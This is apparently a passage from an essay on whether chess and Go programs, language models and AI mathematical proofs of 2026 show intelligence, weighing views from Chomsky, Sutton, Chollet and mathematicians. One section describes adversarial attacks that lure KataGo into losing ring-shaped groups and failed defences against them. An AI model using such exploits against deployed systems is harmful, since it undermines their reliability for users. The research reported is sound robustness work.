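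The largest model reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it had not simply stored the answers.

The model's rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. The ban on search had a small exception. When the model gave each of its five best moves more than a 99% chance of winning, it tended to switch between winning plans, so the team played Stockfish's top choice. This helped the model finish games it had almost won.

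The result refutes the view that grandmaster chess requires massive calculation during the game. A sceptic can reply that Stockfish had done the searching in advance. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, did even better in the same tests without searching, but it had learned from games in which it searched. AlphaGo's policy network is a cleaner example because it used no search in training or play. It learned from human moves and then from games in which the networks chose moves directly. It won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Go program of good amateur standard that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

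*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) later trained a similar network with Stockfish 17 as its teacher and tested it on unfamiliar kinds of position. As the title indicates, the findings favour the view that such networks can recombine what they have learned.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chomsky's own claim, about explanation, needs a different test. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could read many human chess concepts off the program's internal activity, although it had not been trained on human games. This suggests that people may have those concepts because they are useful in chess, rather than because of something peculiar to human thought. It is only a hint, since a network can contain information without using it as a person would.

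In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people did not already have. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with a weaker line from the same search, and found the simplest direction in the network's internal activity that scored higher throughout the better line. They kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6%. They then discarded 27.1% of the rest because human games could account for them just as well.

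Four leading grandmasters tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a small pawn weakness, which let it sacrifice the queen several moves later for a lasting advantage.

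Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The sample was tiny, and the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. Comparing them with grandmasters who had studied other AlphaZero positions would have helped settle this. The earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also describes a failure. One player rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance because the opponent could try to hold on to extra material, whereas AlphaZero gave more weight to space.

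If the result holds up, people can learn something important about *chess* from a winning machine, which is more than a weight-lifter could learn about lifting from Chomsky's bulldozer. But this isn't yet knowledge about chess players. The researchers conjecture that people develop fixed ideas about which concepts matter in which positions, while AlphaZero is more flexible. A study testing this conjecture would bear directly on the claim about explanation.

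### How a weak player beat superhuman Go programs

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned mainly by playing itself. The training used about 14% of the computing that had gone into KataGo. The new program lost to amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which the researchers judged KataGo much stronger than any human.

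The attacking program won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the group. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72% of the games at 10 million simulations per move. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He even won after giving it nine free stones, an enormous head start.

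Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added positions from the attack to its training, but a new version of the attack won 56% of games against the May 2024 program, even when the program ran 65,536 simulations per move. The team then trained a program through nine rounds of attack and defence. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender, beat it 81% of the time at 512 simulations per move. Finally, they tried a different type of network, but ring attacks also beat the program that used it.

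These defeats support the claim about intelligence better than Deep Blue's speed did. They reveal a gap in the learned judgement that was supposed to set these programs apart from brute force, because KataGo misses a danger to the ring that novices can easily learn to see. The attackers had unlimited practice against an opponent that could not learn from its losses, an advantage nobody has against Lee Sedol. But that inability to learn is itself a reason to doubt the program's intelligence. KataGo beats professionals who play normally, but its skill is patchier than that record suggests.

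### Sutton's reply

The computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) answered the brute-force objection in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He recalls that researchers who had tried to give chess programs human knowledge complained after Deep Blue's win that brute force was not a general strategy and that people did not play chess that way. He argues that the first complaint has repeatedly proved wrong. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers made some early progress by building in their own understanding, but then lost to general methods that used more computation. He recommends two such methods, search and learning.

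Sutton's argument is a strong reply to the claim about progress because it also covers speech and vision, which are not games. But the history fits his argument less neatly than he suggests. Deep Blue contained a great deal of grandmasters' knowledge, and AlphaGo began by learning from human moves. AlphaGo's network also applied the same pattern detectors all over the board, which suits Go because its rules are the same everywhere, and this gives Brooks some support. But AlphaZero used the same kind of network for chess, which it suits less well, and still beat Stockfish. Sutton's argument also holds only if computation includes training, since AlphaZero searched far fewer positions than Stockfish.

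Sutton does not discuss whether Deep Blue or AlphaGo was intelligent, and he does not answer the second complaint. He says that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. This advice has worked well for engineers. Chomsky could accept all of it and reply that engineers who follow it have given up trying to explain the mind.

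## Language models, machine proofs and the charge of shifting standards, 2022 to 2026

Sceptics complained that Deep Blue only calculated, and later that AlphaGo and its successors only played games. People who work on artificial intelligence have long been suspicious of this pattern, usually called the AI effect. In *Machines Who Think*, the historian Pamela McCorduck described an "odd paradox" in which people stop treating an ability as a sign of intelligence once a program has it, which leaves AI researchers with only the problems they haven't solved. Rodney Brooks complained similarly in 2002 that people call a system "just computation" as soon as they understand it. On this view, the bulldozer comparison is an excuse that sceptics will repeat after each success, with some other machine in place of the bulldozer.

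In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) accuses sceptics of a "neverending shell game" in which they say that of course AI can do the latest thing, forget they had denied it could, and ask to be woken when it does the next.

Sceptics can have good reason to change their minds about what a task requires. Hofstadter believed that champion-level chess needed general intelligence, and he openly dropped that belief when a program without any won. An objection is more likely to be fair, rather than an excuse, if the sceptic stated the standard before the result, if the objection implies that the machine will fail at something else, and if the sceptic drops it when the machine succeeds at that too.

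Brooks later caught himself shifting. In 2002 he had answered John Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment about someone who replies to messages in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding the language. Brooks argued that the whole system might understand Chinese, and that the example misleads because a person following the rules would be absurdly slow. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, follows its rules at the speed of conversation. Brooks concedes in *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink* that by his old argument it understands Chinese, but he still thinks it doesn't, because it has no grounding in the physical world. He had also expected that a program without such grounding could not keep up a convincing imitation of human language. He calls his arguments "challenged or broken" and his old and present selves incoherent. Keeping the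 conclusion after the prediction failed is what the AI effect would lead one to expect, though Brooks did so openly.

### What Chomsky had committed himself to

Chomsky never offered chess as a mark of intelligence. He dismissed it after Deep Thought's win but before Deep Blue's, so he did not invent his standard to explain away Deep Blue's victory. He later said that people had understood since the 1950s that a program would one day beat a grandmaster.

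Chomsky's claim about explanation is not a prediction about what machines will be able to do. In *Noam Chomsky Speaks on What ChatGPT Is Really Good For* (Polychroniou, 2023), an interviewer asked him whether programs would surpass human capabilities. He answered "definitely yes", provided that "capabilities" meant performance, and added that calculators had done so long ago. His claim is therefore compatible with any machine's success and gives no reason to doubt that machines will succeed.

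Chomsky once described an achievement that would impress him, a machine doing anything at all like the creative activities of a four-year-old. In AlterNet's *Noam Chomsky Is Sick of Hearing About the Robot Takeover*, he contrasts this with the chess win, which he says has "no intellectual interest", and doubts that anyone has any idea how to begin building such a machine. The article mentions a partnership that SoftBank and Honda announced in July 2016, so he set this standard six years before ChatGPT.

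Chomsky didn't say which activities he meant. A four-year-old makes up stories, asks odd questions and produces sentences nobody has said before. Language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text, do at least something like this. Chomsky might reply that the resemblance is superficial because the models string words together from statistical regularities, but that reply concerns how the machine works, and he had asked for a machine that could *do* something. The charge of shifting standards has some force here, though his standard was so vague that it is hard to say whether anything has met it.

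### The case against language models

Chomsky's main argument in 2023 was much older than the models. In *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong* (Katz, 2012), he imagines replacing the physics department with a computer that analyses endless videotapes of what happens outside the window. The computer would predict the next scene better than any physicist, but it would not provide the understanding that physicists seek. This is the 1996 argument about explanation, applied to prediction instead of chess.

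He told Polychroniou a similar story about animal navigation, with an aeroplane in place of the book's bulldozer. In the story, biologists are studying how birds and turtles find their way over thousands of miles, and an engineer tells them the problem is solved because airline pilots do it all the time. Chomsky thought linguists should laugh, as the biologists would, at anyone who offered a chatbot as an account of how children learn to speak.

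Chomsky's new argument was about "impossible languages". He holds that people are born with a universal grammar, which restricts the languages a child can acquire. Human grammars build sentences out of phrases, so a language that formed negatives by always making "not" the third word would be impossible in his sense. He claimed that language models learn such languages just as well as real ones. In Conversations with Tyler's *Noam Chomsky on Language, Left Libertarianism, and Progress* (2023), he compared the models to a periodic table that listed all the elements and all the impossible ones without distinguishing between them. He was replying to the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who had suggested that the models succeed because they detect the underlying structure that Chomsky's theory describes.

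The best-known attack on the models under Chomsky's name goes further. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a *New York Times* essay, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) call explanation "the mark of true intelligence" and accuse ChatGPT of "unintelligence". They write that an explanation must cover what could not be the case as well as what is. Two months later Chomsky told Polychroniou that Watumull was the actual author, and that he and Roberts had been consultants who agreed with the article. But in 1996 Chomsky had treated such claims about intelligence as an empty choice of words, so his own argument did not entitle him to endorse this one.

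The essay also predicts that such programs may well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John refuses to talk, rather than that talking to him is pointless, because they cannot explain the rules of English syntax. Today's chatbots read the sentence correctly and can explain the grammar behind it. Chomsky had a serious stroke in June 2023, so it would be unfair to draw conclusions from his silence about later models.

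### Can language models test theories of language?

Chomsky claimed that language models learn impossible languages as readily as human ones, and he told Polychroniou that the burden of proof lay with those who thought the models revealed something about language. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They trained versions of GPT-2, a small early language model, on ordinary English and on impossible languages made from it by shuffling words, reversing sentences or adding rules that depend on counting. In one, the marker showing whether a verb is singular or plural came four words after the verb. The models learned English more readily than the impossible languages.

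Imry Ziv and colleagues then tried the same method on more languages and more ways of distorting them, in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025). GPT-2 usually learned the real language and its impossible counterpart equally easily, and nothing in the learning curves reliably separated real languages from impossible ones. On this evidence Chomsky may have been roughly right about GPT-2. But he had said the failure followed from the design and no experiment was needed, whereas the two studies produced conflicting results on a question of fact.

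Brooks instead notes that ChatGPT learned grammar although nobody had built any into it, which would have surprised researchers twenty years earlier. He recalls that at MIT hiring meetings in the early 2000s, Chomsky's followers argued that statistical approaches to language would never produce anything useful, because learners needed a universal grammar. That definite prediction was wrong. Brooks allows that the theory may survive in a narrower form. ChatGPT learned from a few orders of magnitude more language than a child hears, so children may still need an innate grammar to learn from so little.

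Linguists can thus learn something from language models even if the models don't resemble children. The models' success refutes the view that nothing could learn grammar without innate rules for it, but it doesn't show how children learn grammar, which was Chomsky's question.

### Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, gave the brute-force objection a precise form in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He separates skill, which is how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. With enough built-in knowledge or enough practice, he argues, a developer can obtain almost any level of skill without much intelligence. In outline, and without its weighting terms, his measure is the average over a range of tasks of

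generalisation difficulty / (built-in knowledge + experience)

where generalisation difficulty is how far the task departs from what the system has prepared for.

This formula doesn't include computation, so Deep Blue's speed has no effect on its score. It scores badly because its chess knowledge was built in. AlphaZero had far less built in but needed vastly more practice than a person. Chollet thus keeps the reasonable part of the objection and drops the part about brute force.

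He also published a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, scored 0%, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with much more computation.

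Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never seen, which he had not said of earlier language models. He denied that it had general intelligence and predicted that it would score under 30% on a harder version of the test, then in preparation. When that version came out in March 2025, o3 scored about 3%. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% on it in February 2026. A third version uses small video games without instructions.

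Chollet stated his definition of intelligence before any of these results, made a prediction that could have failed, and changed his assessment when o3 did well. This record counts against the charge a critic could make, that he moves the goalposts by introducing a new test whenever machines do well on the old one. He also said the series would end, and general intelligence would have arrived, when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. His objection is the fairest of those considered here, though it becomes harder to sustain with each version of the test that machines master.

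### Why breadth matters

Chomsky's image gets much of its force from the fact that a bulldozer that won at weight-lifting could not go on to win at fencing. It fitted Deep Blue well, since Deep Blue could only play chess, but it fits language models badly. On her page *Mathematics and AI* (2026), the Oxford computer scientist Leslie Ann Goldberg describes solving research problems with a single request, in which she tells a model to solve the problem, check the result, write a computer-verifiable version, and produce the paper.

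In 1997 a sceptic could say, largely correctly, that winning at chess brought machines with broad abilities no nearer. That claim makes little sense for a mathematical result from a system that can also converse and write programs. A sceptic can still follow Chollet and argue that breadth is only a large collection of skills, each acquired through enormous practice. Goldberg herself considers it a key ingredient that the models have taken in all of past mathematics, which no person can do. Open problems are a useful test of the sceptic's reply, because the training text cannot have contained their solutions.

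### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems that are too hard to solve exactly, it is NP-hard to improve even slightly on the approximation that a standard method provides. A fast way to do so would also solve a huge family of problems for which nobody expects a fast method.

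On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the company's models had proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which includes the original hypothesis of 1859. The original hypothesis is, roughly, that the number of primes up to *n* differs by only around √*n* from the number expected if each whole number *x* had a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime. According to Aaronson (2026), the proof takes up 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. His paper's title, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mocks a dismissive name for language models that dates from 2021.

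Three days later, models from Anthropic and then OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, according to Aaronson's (2026) *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. This means that no formula-like circuit of manageable size can compute the permanent, a quantity that resembles the determinant of a grid of numbers but is much harder to calculate. The models had proved that something is impossible, although Watumull had said that programs like ChatGPT could not tell the possible from the impossible.

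Several mathematicians had said beforehand what they thought the models could do. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the number theorist Daniel Litt said of algebraic geometry and number theory that "the models are just not that good". The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* dates the interview to January 2026 and calls Litt's assessment obsolete by May. Litt was describing the models of the day and stated no principle about machines, so his was an honest judgement that went out of date. Goldberg did not believe that AI could solve major problems until she saw it do so at the end of July, and then she said so.

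The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers came closer to naming a test. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) argued in August that if models were better than all people at every aspect of mathematics, their speed would have produced many more results than had appeared so far. The 372 results that arrived eight weeks later removed his reason for doubting that models were better at everything, but they don't prove it, since great strength in some areas could also produce a flood of results.

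### A new construction, or enough computing power?

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind who welcomes AI in mathematics, has brought the brute-force objection to that field. He writes in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that some celebrated problems may turn out not to be especially difficult, because machines with enough computing power can solve problems that people thought required exceptional ingenuity. Hofstadter had drawn the same conclusion about chess. The inference is no safer in mathematics, because solving a problem by machine doesn't show that the machine lacked ingenuity.

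The proof itself is better evidence. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years, read it on the night of its release. Proofs in this field often depend on a code, a redundant way of writing a proposed solution that lets a checker detect errors by reading only a few symbols. In messages printed in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she says that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", which is neither the long code nor the short code that specialists knew. She also calls the paper horribly written, with irrelevant citations and steps she could not see a justification for, and suspects that a more natural proof may exist.

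This was her first reaction, but she is an expert and had little reason to overpraise a model that had found the result before she did. If she is right, the model did more than apply known methods quickly. In Chollet's terms, the proof was some distance from anything in the model's experience, though nobody knows how to measure that distance.

Nestor Guillen had considered such a case before it arose. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (2026), an essay he wrote mostly in August, he asks what it would mean to wake up to a language model's answer to the Riemann hypothesis. He proposes that mathematicians should take communal pride in an insightful result, since the models draw on their work. He thus sees the machine's success as partly human, without denying that its ideas could be new.

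### What mathematics is for

On 11 September 2026 Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They object to AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that a rush of true-or-false answers could damage the field. The declaration opens by granting that language models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields. Its objection is about what mathematics is for, so it is not an example of critics shifting their standards after a machine succeeds.

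Ng (2026), in *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, traces the medallists' standard to an essay that the mathematician William Thurston wrote more than thirty years ago. Peter Scholze, one of the signatories, had already told Universiteit Leiden (2026) in June that the goal of research was "human understanding of mathematics".

But not all mathematicians lived by that standard. M. Levent Doğan, whose reply appeared beside Nguyen's in Proofs and Prompts, agrees that understanding matters more than results but observes that universities have always rewarded papers. He finds it strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. He also asks why anyone should assume that AI will remain poor at understanding. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) adds that some mathematicians, including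 himself, seek understanding mainly to solve problems.

Doğan's second question will test the declaration. The medallists write that a solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Moshkovitz's experience suggests that a machine's solution can contain a new idea and still baffle experts. Models may later explain such proofs clearly, and she has already used OpenAI's Astra to piece together claims scattered through the paper. If models do explain them clearly, a mathematician who objected only that machine proofs were obscure would have to drop the objection. Someone who agrees with Scholze that the goal is for people to understand could still object, but the objection would be about people rather than machines.

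The proofs also leave something to study, unlike a lifted weight. Moshkovitz expects to learn a lot "from the aliens", and Aaronson thinks mathematicians will spend years reconstructing the ideas behind the Riemann proof. They will learn about mathematics, as grandmasters learned about chess from AlphaZero, but not necessarily about how mathematicians think.

On that last subject, Gowers provides strong evidence for Chomsky. His group at Cambridge had been trying to make computers prove interesting theorems by working out how people prove them. Language models now prove such theorems without the group's insights, and he writes that he has had to accept Sutton's bitter lesson. He still thinks how people prove theorems is worth studying. The models' success has not explained it, just as Deep Blue's win did not explain how Kasparov played chess.

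In a 2024 *New Yorker* essay, *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, the writer Ted Chiang compared students who have ChatGPT do their assignments to people who bring a forklift into the weight room. The weights go up, but nobody gets stronger. Unlike Chomsky's bulldozer comparison, which was about what a machine's victory can teach us, Chiang's is about what people lose when a machine does the work for them. His argument would hold even if the machine were highly intelligent.

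The medallists share this worry, since they set problems mainly to develop the students' skills. Gowers, who did not sign, gives an example from his childhood. At about eleven he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by writing out the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those. He made no progress on the theorem, but when he later studied difference sequences at school, he understood them much better than he would have otherwise.
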